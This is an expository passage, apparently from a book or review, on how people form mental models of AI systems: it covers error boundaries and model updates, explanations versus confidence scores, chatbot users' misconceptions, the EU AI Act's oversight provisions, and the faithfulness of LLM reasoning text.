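People also want explanations for reasons that have little to do with prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier review that lists four: justifying decisions, controlling a system, improving it and discovering something new. For example, staff at a bank whose software flags a payment as fraudulent need to know which factors led to the warning and how confident the software is.

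Someone refused a loan usually doesn't care what the model would predict for other applicants. If an attribution shows that a missed payment counted heavily against them, and they never missed one, they can ask the lender to correct the record and decide again. The explanation is useful to them even if they would fail every question in a simulatability test. But it must be right about what affected this decision, or they may waste time disputing something that made no difference.

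Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues defend transparent models partly on the grounds that transparency makes faults easier to find. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment in their own experiment, for example, by looking at the formula and noticing how much it added for each bathroom. Seeing the same formula seems to have made participants less likely to correct the resulting price, but participants were trying to price apartments one at a time, while the researchers were looking for a weakness in the model. But looking for weaknesses isn't always enough. Kaur and colleagues asked their data scientists questions designed to bring out the problems, and most problems still went unnoticed.

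An explanation may also teach people about the subject. In a pilot for the third price experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-input formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's than others did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think these participants had learned the value of a bathroom and a square foot. This probably made them better at pricing ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than people, though it might also have taught them to overvalue bathrooms.

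Each of these uses needs its own test. Kaur and colleagues tested debugging by planting faults and counting how many people found them. A lender could put an error in a fictional applicant's record and see whether people spot it using the explanation. To test learning, researchers could take the model away and compare people's estimates with real sale prices.

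## An AI adviser that errs in patterns: learning when to overrule it

Someone who gets advice from an AI system can see what it recommends, so they need to know when the advice is likely to be wrong more than they need to predict it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) calls the line between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary.

One of their examples is a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital after going home. A doctor uses the predictions to decide whom to place in a costly outpatient programme. Suppose the model is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. A doctor who has noticed this can correct every mistake without knowing anything about how the model works.

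### Marvin and the assembly line

Bansal and colleagues used a game to study how people learn an error boundary. Players decided whether each object on an assembly line was defective. An AI system called Marvin recommended an answer, and players could accept it or press a "Compute" button, which always gave the right answer. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and got nothing for pressing Compute. After each object, they found out how they had done.

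The game decided at random which objects were defective, so players couldn't get better at spotting defects. They could only learn to predict when Marvin, the AI adviser, would be wrong. A player who always accepts Marvin's advice gains 4 cents when it is right and loses 16 cents when it is wrong. If Marvin is right about 80% of objects, that player earns nothing on average. Always pressing Compute also earns nothing. A player who knows the error boundary can accept the advice when it is right and press Compute when it is wrong, which earns an average of 3.2 cents per object.

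On average, players got closer to the best possible score as they played. In one player's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. The player lost money on a small red circle and began overruling Marvin on those, but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones. After more losses, they overruled it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on another red one. After that, they treated all small circles alike and made no more mistakes.

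For most of the game, this player's mental model was too narrow. A player who distrusted Marvin about all small objects would have had too broad a model. A model that is too narrow costs more in this game, because accepting a wrong answer loses 16 cents, while pressing Compute unnecessarily gives up only 4.

### How regular do the errors have to be?

Players scored higher when one description, such as "red squares", covered all of Marvin's errors than when they needed two, such as "red squares and small circles". They did worse when the objects had more visible features, which left more possible patterns to consider. But with the number of features held constant, scores rose when a single description had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attributed to the errors being more specific.

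They also made the patterns less reliable. Marvin was wrong about only 85% of the objects that fitted the description in one version and 70% in a second, but right about every object that didn't. This made learning harder, though more and more players made the best choice as the game went on. In another version, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted and 15% of those that didn't, and the share of players making the best choice stayed close to half throughout the game.

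The payments may explain part of this. When Marvin was never wrong outside the pattern, accepting its advice there earned a guaranteed 4 cents. With a 15% chance of error, it earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players who understood the pattern may still have thought the risk wasn't worth taking. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove people who weren't trying, which probably made the patterns look easier to learn than they were.

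They advise developers to consider a slightly less accurate model if users can learn its errors more easily. In the game, a player who knows the pattern in Marvin's errors can earn 3.2 cents per object when Marvin is right only 80% of the time. If the errors followed no pattern, Marvin would have to be right 96% of the time for a player who accepted everything to earn as much. That comparison depends on the heavy penalty and on a Compute button that never fails. A doctor who overrules a model may be wrong too, and has to spend time on each patient.

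Outside a game, an AI's errors can look random even when they aren't. For example, a model that advises a doctor may use recent test results that the doctor hasn't seen. If its errors depend on those results, the doctor will see it succeed with one patient and fail with another who seems identical. The uneven abilities of LLMs are probably even harder to learn.

### When an update moves the errors

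An update that makes a model more accurate can make its users less accurate. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

In the hospital example, suppose the old model advises on 100 patients and is wrong about 10, all young people with low blood pressure. The doctor knows this pattern and overrules the model on all 10, so together they get all 100 right. The new model is wrong about only seven patients, but five of them are elderly, and the doctor learned from the old model to trust its advice on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know the model has changed and carries on as before.

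| Patients | Number | What the doctor does | Old model's errors | New model's errors | Errors left after the doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low blood pressure | 10 | Overrules the model | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 90 | Accepts its advice | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| All | 100 | | 10 | 7 | 5 |

The model's score has risen from 90 to 93, but the score for the doctor and the model together has fallen from 100 to 95. The old model was right about 90 patients and the new one is right about 85 of those, so compatibility is 85/90, or about 94%. Even at that level, the other five patients account for every mistake the doctor now makes. As with mode confusion, the doctor is acting as if the system had not changed. If all seven of the new model's errors had been among the young patients, compatibility would have been 100% and the doctor would have made no mistakes.

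Bansal and colleagues tested this with the assembly-line game. After 75 of the 150 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, which only narrowed the pattern of errors, for example from blue squares to small blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin had got right before. Players with the compatible update earned more than players whose Marvin stayed the same. Those with the incompatible update earned less, even though their Marvin had become more accurate, because they had to learn a new pattern. Their results later stabilised, so the better model might have made up for the disruption in a longer game.

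Ordinary training does little to prevent such disruption. The researchers trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for each old model and 5,000 for each new one. The new models all predicted better, but their compatibility with the old ones was only 40% to 76%. Most real updates are probably less drastic than this jump in training data.

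The usual training method penalises a model's errors without regard to what the previous version did. Bansal and colleagues added an extra penalty for getting an example wrong when the old model had got it right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × (ordinary penalty on examples the old model got right)

Developers choose the weight λ. Raising it at first made the new models more compatible while barely reducing accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. A developer who can't avoid new errors could at least tell users where to expect them. A note saying "now less reliable for elderly patients" would have prevented the doctor's five mistakes if the doctor had read it.

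### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Learning from losses is slow, and in a hospital it would be dangerous. It would be better if explanations of the AI's recommendations alerted people to the wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, point out that explanations had helped people make decisions in earlier studies, but the AI system alone would have done better still. In one study, people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the system's help, while the system alone was right 87% of the time.

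The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online. Those who passed a screening test either judged whether 50 beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The AI system was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the admission test questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the admission test questions.

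On all three tasks, people helped by the system did better than people alone or the system alone. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, and people shown the recommendation and confidence score got 89%. With the words behind the recommendation highlighted, people got 88%. No kind of explanation, even one written or chosen by a person, improved significantly on the confidence score.

These averages combine two opposite effects. With the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining only the recommended answer made people more likely to accept the system's advice, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For the beer reviews, the overall scores limit how much wrong advice people can have accepted. Eight of the 50 recommendations were wrong, and accepting any of them was a mistake. People made an average of about 5.5 mistakes without explanations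 and six with them, including any they made by rejecting good advice. So they accepted at most about 70% of the wrong recommendations without explanations and 75% with them.

With the book reviews, by contrast, explaining the recommended answer made people about 5% more accurate when the system was wrong. People working alone didn't make most of the system's mistakes on these reviews, and Bansal and colleagues think participants noticed the mistakes and became more careful.

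The confidence score may have left explanations with little to add, because it was already a good guide to the error boundary. The system got one wrong among the 25 beer reviews with the highest confidence scores and seven wrong among the other 25, and the figures for books were the same. Anyone who checked only the less confident half could have caught seven of the eight errors in each set. Among participants who said they used the score, about a quarter had settled on a cut-off, such as trusting anything above 85%, which would miss any errors above it.

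The researchers also tried explaining both possible answers whenever the system's confidence was low. People then agreed with the system less often in those cases, but they did not become significantly more accurate overall. People can doubt a recommendation without knowing the right answer. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw these explanations with phrases chosen by a person found the system helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score, but the first group made no better decisions.

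In every version, people saw the recommendation before forming their own view, which may have made it harder to reject. Doctors judging patients may also use explanations differently from online workers judging beer reviews.

### Pineapples first or carrots first

People meet a system's errors in no particular order, and the first ones may influence how they treat it later. *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which 110 students used a search tool on 30 cooking videos to check whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. The tool recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. Everyone checked the same rules, but 57 students started with four that suited the tool and 53 with four that exposed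 its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, such as which parts of a video had led to the tool's answer.

Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first misjudged fewer of the rules than those who saw its strengths first, who seem to have kept relying on it after it became unreliable. However, the first group also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and they were no better at estimating its accuracy on the things it was bad at. They therefore seem to have done better because they were warier in general, not because they knew better where the tool would err. Being wary took little effort in this task, because the students could watch the videos themselves. With thousands of hours of video, distrusting the tool about things it recognises well would waste a lot of time.

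Explanations did not correct these first impressions and had no significant effect on mistakes. Nourani and colleagues asked students to predict whether the tool would match particular frames to a search. Students were right about 60% of the time whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50% for guessing, but those who had seen explanations were more confident in their predictions.

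The order of the rules explained only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Checking the rules took about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how long a first impression lasts. Nourani and colleagues suggest that designers use an initial training phase to control what users see first. Telling users about the system's limits may also help, as it did for the drivers in Beggiato and Krems's simulator.

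### Which sentences need a professional translator?

A translation can contain both harmless and serious mistakes, so accepting or rejecting all of it isn't always the right choice. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) studied whether people could tell which sentences would cause problems later.

Forty-five people worked through 16 short passages. They could listen to each sentence in French and read an English translation by Whisper, a widely used speech-translation system. They could then replace any of the sentences with a professional translation before a language model answered a multiple-choice question from the English text. A correct answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence replaced, so replacing one sentence out of four left nine points and replacing all four left none. A wrong answer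 lost them six points.

Eleven of the 16 translations contained errors that would lead to a wrong answer. Someone who never asked for a professional translation would have scored −6, from five gains of 12 and eleven losses of 6, and someone who always asked for one would have scored zero. Participants averaged 45, so they had some idea of when to ask.

People with intermediate or fluent French improved with practice, and the intermediate group improved fastest. People with basic French did not learn to choose more precisely, and tended to replace extra sentences to be safe. Participants learned most readily from English that was incomplete or unnatural, and from French that was noisy or easy to mishear. They had the most trouble using the topic as a clue, although Whisper tended to do worse on sport than on science. This suggests they would often miss mistakes in translations that read smoothly.

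Han and colleagues also compared two kinds of help. Fifteen people saw a transcript of the French speech, 15 saw likely errors highlighted in the English, and 15 saw neither.

| Help | Average total score | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 64.6% |
| Transcript | 49.8 | 68.0% |
| Highlighted errors | 38.5 | 70.0% |

People often replaced any sentence that contained a highlight, which prevented wrong answers but used up points. Han and colleagues conclude that highlights encourage overreliance and do little for people's mental models. But the scores depend on the price of a professional translation. In a hospital, where a mistranslation could harm someone, it might be sensible to replace a few sentences too many, and highlights would then look like the best kind of help. Removing the highlights halfway through would have shown more directly what people had learned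 from them. The highlights were also better than a real user could expect, because the program that made them could compare the translation with a correct English text.

The comparison is uncertain because only four to seven people at each level of French received each kind of help. Intermediate speakers scored higher with transcripts than without help (57 against 30), while fluent speakers scored lower (54 against 71). Han and colleagues report that their key results are statistically significant, but one or two unusual participants could still change averages like these considerably.

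### Telling users where a system is weak

Nobody told the player in the assembly-line game that Marvin was wrong about small circles. One sentence saying so would have prevented most of their losses. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well a system performs on particular groups of cases like this. Developers would first have to find those groups through testing.

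Knowing when an AI system errs can help users do more than overrule it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people fought simulated battles with the help of AI systems that had been deliberately given faults. One system stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of Marines. Participants who understood the fault knew when not to use the system, and they could also use their own troops to draw enemies out of that corner so that it would keep working. However, these faults followed exact rules, and few real weaknesses are that regular.

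The translation study more recently tested a related idea by highlighting suspected errors in a particular output. Like the red message about unusual apartments in the price experiments, the highlights helped people avoid some of the system's mistakes. People can apply a general description to cases no program has flagged, but they may forget it, as drivers forgot the limits of cruise control that they hadn't encountered. A system could combine the two by showing the description only when a case belongs to a group it handles badly. Much is still unknown about which errors people can learn to anticipate, and *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

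### What Article 14 expects of overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to understand their "relevant capacities and limitations", notice when something goes wrong, interpret the output correctly, and disregard it or stop the system when necessary. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Article 14 does not say how anyone should check that overseers understand the limitations, so a provider might think it enough to list them in a manual. Asking overseers to pick out the cases a system is likely to get wrong would be a much better check.

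These obligations were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed most of the requirements for high-risk systems (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Those requirements will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into other products from 2 August 2028 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act*, 2026).

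## Chatbots: guessing what a model can do from the answers seen

Marvin judged objects on an assembly line and Whisper translated speech, so their users had to learn the error boundary for only one kind of task. A chatbot built on an LLM will attempt almost any task people give it. Nobody can test it on all of them first, so people see how it does on a few questions and guess how it would do on others.

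### Why a few answers are a poor guide

An LLM can give different answers to the same question. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the program around it usually picks one partly at random. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) therefore distinguishes what a model has learned from the sample a user sees. Someone who asks once and gets a good answer has seen one sample, and the next may be worse.

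Someone who can do calculus can almost certainly add, but an LLM may succeed at something people find hard and fail at something they find easy. Researchers call such uneven abilities "jagged". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small differences in phrasing or formatting can also change whether a model succeeds. It cites an experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made their work worse on others that looked similar.

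The wording of an answer doesn't help much either, because a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. *PatchLens* (2026), which includes a quiz on language models for non-experts, asks what to make of a model that writes "I am 99% sure that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin." The model generated the "99%" in the same way as the rest of the sentence, so the number may have little to do with how likely the claim is to be true.

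Finally, as Hoefer notes in *Designing AI Systems for Mental Model Development*, a company can replace the LLM inside a product without changing the product's name or appearance. Users may then make the same mistake as the doctor who kept overruling an updated model on the wrong patients. They may also miss improvements. Hoefer cites research on Siri and Alexa users who learned early on what the assistants could not do and did not test those limits again after the assistants improved.

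### Nineteen thousand guesses

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people generalise from one answer to another. They took 16,347 questions from two standard tests of LLMs, covering 79 tasks from law and medicine to logic puzzles. Participants recruited online each worked through 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, participants estimated how likely an LLM was to get one question right, then saw how an LLM had answered the other and could revise their estimate.

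For most pairs chosen at random, people didn't change their estimate. This is sensible, since a correct answer about a television sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and they used mostly those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 responses in total.

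People's reactions were fairly predictable. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 64% for GPT-4, which was given ten examples, and 60% for a formula that used only whether the LLM's first answer was right. BERT also predicted that people would react more often to a wrong answer (46% of the time) than to a right one (32%). For example, an LLM that gets a basic question about colours right gives people no reason to think it can do advanced chemistry, but if it gets the question wrong, they are likely to doubt its chemistry too.

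These expectations would work well for a person, but Llama-2 (70B), one of the LLMs in the study, often did not meet them. It correctly worked out a quantity in economics but got a simple sum wrong. It tracked which players had swapped positions in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

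Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions. They told participants that some answers came from humans and some from AI systems, but not which. Participants' estimates matched the humans' performance better than the LLMs'. Humans were more often right when participants were more confident in them, but this relationship was less clear for LLMs.

### How a more capable model could do worse

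Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both get all arithmetic right. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but, strangely, not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees the second model solve a few hard problems may trust it with all their mathematics, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong. The first model will make no mistakes if the same user gives it only arithmetic.

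To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight LLMs on 500 pairs of questions, using BERT to estimate how confident people would be about each answer. They scored each case as follows:

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the LLM's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is people's estimated confidence that it will be right. The weight α sets how much more it matters to doubt a wrong answer than to trust a right one. If α is 1, people should use the LLM whenever they are more than 50% confident, but if α is 99, they should be at least 99% confident. The researchers then rescaled the averages to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

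| Confidence needed | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best when the penalty for mistakes was small and worst when it was largest. Vafa and colleagues concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

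The evidence for that reversal is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% level, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. For every model, the scores imply that people gave these answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. GPT-4's disadvantage is only one or two percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 500 pairs. The rescaling also removes the benefit of making fewer mistakes. People might be slightly worse at doubting GPT-4's wrong answers and still accept fewer of them, because it gives fewer. The study provides stronger evidence that people were bad at telling where any of these models would fail.

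The study also tested what people infer from a single answer, whereas regular users see many. Vafa and colleagues predicted that people's expectations would change as they learned more about LLMs.

### Is it hard for people, or hard for the model?

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people's expectations of a chatbot depend partly on how hard a task is for humans. Participants predicted how ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, would do on school mathematics problems. ChatGPT got 82% of them right, and its chance of success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on the harder problems, though difficulty affected these predictions only about half as strongly as their predictions for a human.

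Newer models still have this problem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They failed about 40% of the time when asked to produce or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly. When asked to judge whether something was an example, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that they did not.

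Mancoridis and colleagues explain why people misjudge what a model can do from the answers they have seen. A few exam questions can test a student's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. If a model can get the definition right and the examples wrong, an examiner can't infer as much from its correct definition as from a student's. The models in the study are now well behind the best ones, so the failure rates are probably out of date, but the argument still applies to any model whose mistakes differ from people's.

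People may not always mind when an AI tool fails at easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, then asked how much they would pay to use it for a chance to win 50 cents. People who had seen one error offered 27 cents on average, and those who had seen five offered 21. People who had seen it fail on the easiest diagrams offered 23 cents, compared with 25 from those who had seen it fail on the hardest, but this difference was not significant. The researchers had designed the experiment to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. They suggest that errors on easy diagrams and errors on hard ones formed patterns that were about equally easy to notice. If so, people may accept a tool that fails at easy tasks as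 long as they can see where it fails.

Users can't reliably learn what a model can do by asking it. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had LLMs estimate their chances on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated how often it would succeed, although most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

### Search engine, database, word predictor, person

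People also reason from an idea of what kind of thing a chatbot is. *Exploring users' mental models of conversational agents* (Cena and Grasso, 2025) reviewed 48 studies and found that an agent's communication style, embodiment and role influence these ideas. Four of these ideas are common in the recent literature, and each is partly right, though there is little evidence there of how many people hold each one.

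Lin cites evidence that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one. The confusion is understandable because many chatbots can now search the web, but *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), an educational jigsaw puzzle, warns that what a model generates may not agree with what it finds online. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine will expect every reference it gives to exist. In the US case *Mata v. Avianca*, a legal filing cited cases that a chatbot had made up.

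Others think of a chatbot as a database. One of Vafa and colleagues' respondents thought the LLM had "a database of regular and already answered questions", and so expected it to answer the next question easily. Someone who thinks this way might ask a chatbot whether a certain novel was in its training data, as if searching a library catalogue. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* points out that the model has no access to that data after training, so Google's Gemini can't tell users what was in its own training data any better than it can tell them what was in ChatGPT's.

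The idea that an LLM only predicts the next word comes closest to describing how it works, but it misleads people who conclude that a chatbot can't do anything difficult. Lin gives the example of GeneGPT, which connected a language model to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model was still predicting words, but some of those words were instructions to look something up. Like the feedback theory of thermostats, this account is accurate but leaves out something users need.

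People who think of a chatbot as a person judge its mistakes as they would judge a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current and expectant parents some useless answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is useless but understandable, while advice on baby food seems absurd. Of the parents who saw the more understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. The chatbot was helpful about 95% of the time, according to Colloquy's *Pitfalls of Anthropomorphism*, a podcast episode in which Raux discusses the work. An answer about baby food was therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot's other advice was bad, although it would be a bad sign from a human adviser.

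Users may not stick to one of these ideas. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students and found that they switched between treating an LLM as a tool and as a person, depending on the problem. Viana and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that this can be comfortable because people can forgive a social partner's slip and so avoid reconsidering how reliable the partner is.

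### A malfunction or a will of its own?

Users can interpret the same strange reply differently. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people react when a chatbot produces nonsense. People who had a background in computer science or used LLMs heavily treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the system had produced it of its own accord. They found it uncanny, and some developed a general fear of AI as a result.

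Users who recognise a nonsensical reply as a malfunction can rephrase the question or start a new conversation, instead of assuming the chatbot meant it and looking for a motive, which won't help them predict the next reply. A one-sentence warning before first use that the system sometimes produces nonsense, and that this is a fault, might prevent much of the alarm.

Experience also seems to make people more willing to challenge bad answers. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) found that skilled users' conversations contained more failures than other people's, because they attempted harder tasks. But when a failure occurred, skilled users were more likely to show that they had noticed it. Less skilled users may have noticed some failures and said nothing, so the actual difference in noticing could be smaller than the conversations suggest.

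Technical experience can also hinder users. Hoefer watched 18 people use a calendar that turned spoken accounts of their day into entries. The computer science students were the most cautious. Some participants gave it one short statement at a time because they had learned to talk that way to Siri or Zoom's transcription feature, though the calendar could generally handle long, rambling stories. People with less technical experience were more willing to experiment, and talked to it more as they would to a friend.

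### Moving from one chatbot to another

Habits learned with one chatbot can also mislead people using another, even when the two look almost identical. The models Mancoridis and colleagues tested were good at defining concepts overall, but they differed in how well they could use them. Claude 3.5 failed 23% of the time when asked to produce an example of a concept it had defined correctly, while Qwen2-VL failed 62% of the time. Someone used to Claude 3.5 would have had some reason to take a good definition as a sign that the model could use the concept, but would have been wrong to do so with Qwen2-VL.

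Chatbots can also differ in how often they guess rather than admit they don't know something. Suppose two chatbots each get 60 out of 100 factual questions right. On the other 40, the first guesses wrongly four times and says 36 times that it doesn't know. Its user learns, correctly, that it is nearly always right when it answers. The second guesses wrongly 20 times and says 20 times that it doesn't know, so a quarter of its answers (20 out of 80) are wrong. Someone who switches from the first to the second will trust far too many of these answers. Someone who switches the other way may waste time checking answers that are almost all correct.

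A model that tends to guess when it lacks information may still give fewer wrong answers than one that rarely guesses, if it has much more information to draw on. But the tendency to guess does affect how far users should trust a model's answers. A company could tell users in one line how often its model guesses, and update that line when the model changes.

### Does it help to think of a chatbot as a person?

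There is a reasonable case for predicting a chatbot's replies by treating it like a person. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of explaining a complex system: by its physical workings, by what it is designed for, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and intentions. Nobody can predict a chatbot's reply by following billions of calculations, and its purpose is too general to narrow the possibilities much. LLMs learned from text that people wrote, so asking what a person would write is an obvious alternative, and it often works. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in dozens of published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where one factor changed the effect of another.

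Some of that success may come from memorised results, since published experiments can end up in training data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared LLMs' predictions with people's on new scenarios. It also warns that when an LLM's answers resemble people's, even researchers start to expect it to generalise as people do. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that LLMs generalise to similar wording more than to similar meaning. LLMs had seemed to judge moral scenarios much as people do, but the match became unreliable when the researchers reworded them.

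Ordinary users tend to overestimate how closely a chatbot's choices resemble people's. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on someone's behalf in a series of decisions. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether presenting an AI as less human would help people decide when to use it. They gave 117 people a series of mathematics problems to delegate to either a human or an AI. Humans were better at the easy problems (78% right against 66%) and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to delegate the easy problems to humans and the rest to the AI. Half the participants saw an AI that had a name and typed out its answers, while the others saw a plain "black box". After seeing the results of 60 decisions,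 73% of the black-box group chose the best policy, compared with 55% of the other group. Experience alone had not corrected the mistake of handing everything to the AI, which 15% of the black-box group and 34% of the other group still did.

The way LLMs are described affects how people see them, as appearance does. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people a video of up to five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video credited LLMs with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, though their ratings were still low (2.76 on a seven-point scale, against 2.40 for everyone else). They did not trust LLMs more, and they trusted them less than people who saw the tool video. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who saw the machine video were less likely to go along with answers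 that contradicted themselves. The lesson on how CoAuthor worked had no such benefit, perhaps because people there were looking for spelling mistakes rather than contradictions. Looking for contradictions also doesn't help people spot a wrong answer that is consistent.

Comparing a chatbot with a person helps users predict how it will interpret a request, and would have encouraged Hoefer's more cautious participants to speak naturally. But the comparison is a poor guide to whether success at one task means success at another, or whether a confident answer is correct. It can also mislead people about apologies. Ammari and colleagues analysed 10,536 messages from 36 students' conversations and found that apologies from ChatGPT were the best predictor of students using it more the following week. Users may expect a chatbot that apologises to try not to repeat the mistake, as a colleague usually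 would, but the apology doesn't change the underlying model, and unless the product saves a note of the correction, the next conversation starts without it.

Users can better judge whether a chatbot can do a task by testing it on that task. A shop owner who wants a chatbot to calculate refunds could give it ten past cases with known answers, word some of them in different ways and run each more than once. The owner would learn much more about its refund calculations from this test than from seeing it write a good letter to a customer, but would need to repeat the test when the model changes.

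## Reasoning text and agents: explanations written by the system itself

An LLM can explain its own answers in ordinary sentences and reply when a user asks for more detail, which SHAP's charts and EluciDebug's word lists could not do. But it produces an explanation the way it produces any other text, by continuing what came before. An explanation can therefore sound right without being faithful, that is, without reporting what actually produced the output.

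Many current models generate reasoning text, also called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer continues from this text, so the text can influence the answer, but the answer may also depend on things the text leaves out. Reasoning text is faithful if it mentions everything that affected the answer and the answer depended on the steps it gives.

Users often see only a summary of the reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI return short summaries, typically written by a cheaper, less capable model, to customers who use their models through a programming interface, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). A summary can misreport the reasoning text, or accurately report reasoning that was itself unfaithful. One summary covered only how to format the answer and left out the mathematics.

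A user can also ask for an explanation after reading the answer. The model then writes new text, which may give plausible reasons that played no part in producing the answer. The explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what the answer depended on, so that changing those things would change the answer in the way the explanation describes.

*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (Pafla, Larson and colleagues, 2026) shows why that is hard to check. Its example is an imaginary clinic that uses a simple score to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. Patients get 1 point for an abnormal heart tracing, 1 for raised troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and 0.5 for being over 65, and lose 1 if there is a clear cause unrelated to the heart. Those with at least 2 points see the specialist. A 70-year-old with an abnormal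 tracing and raised troponin scores 2.5. If a doctor asks what would happen with normal troponin, anyone can work out that the score would be 1.5 and the patient would not qualify.

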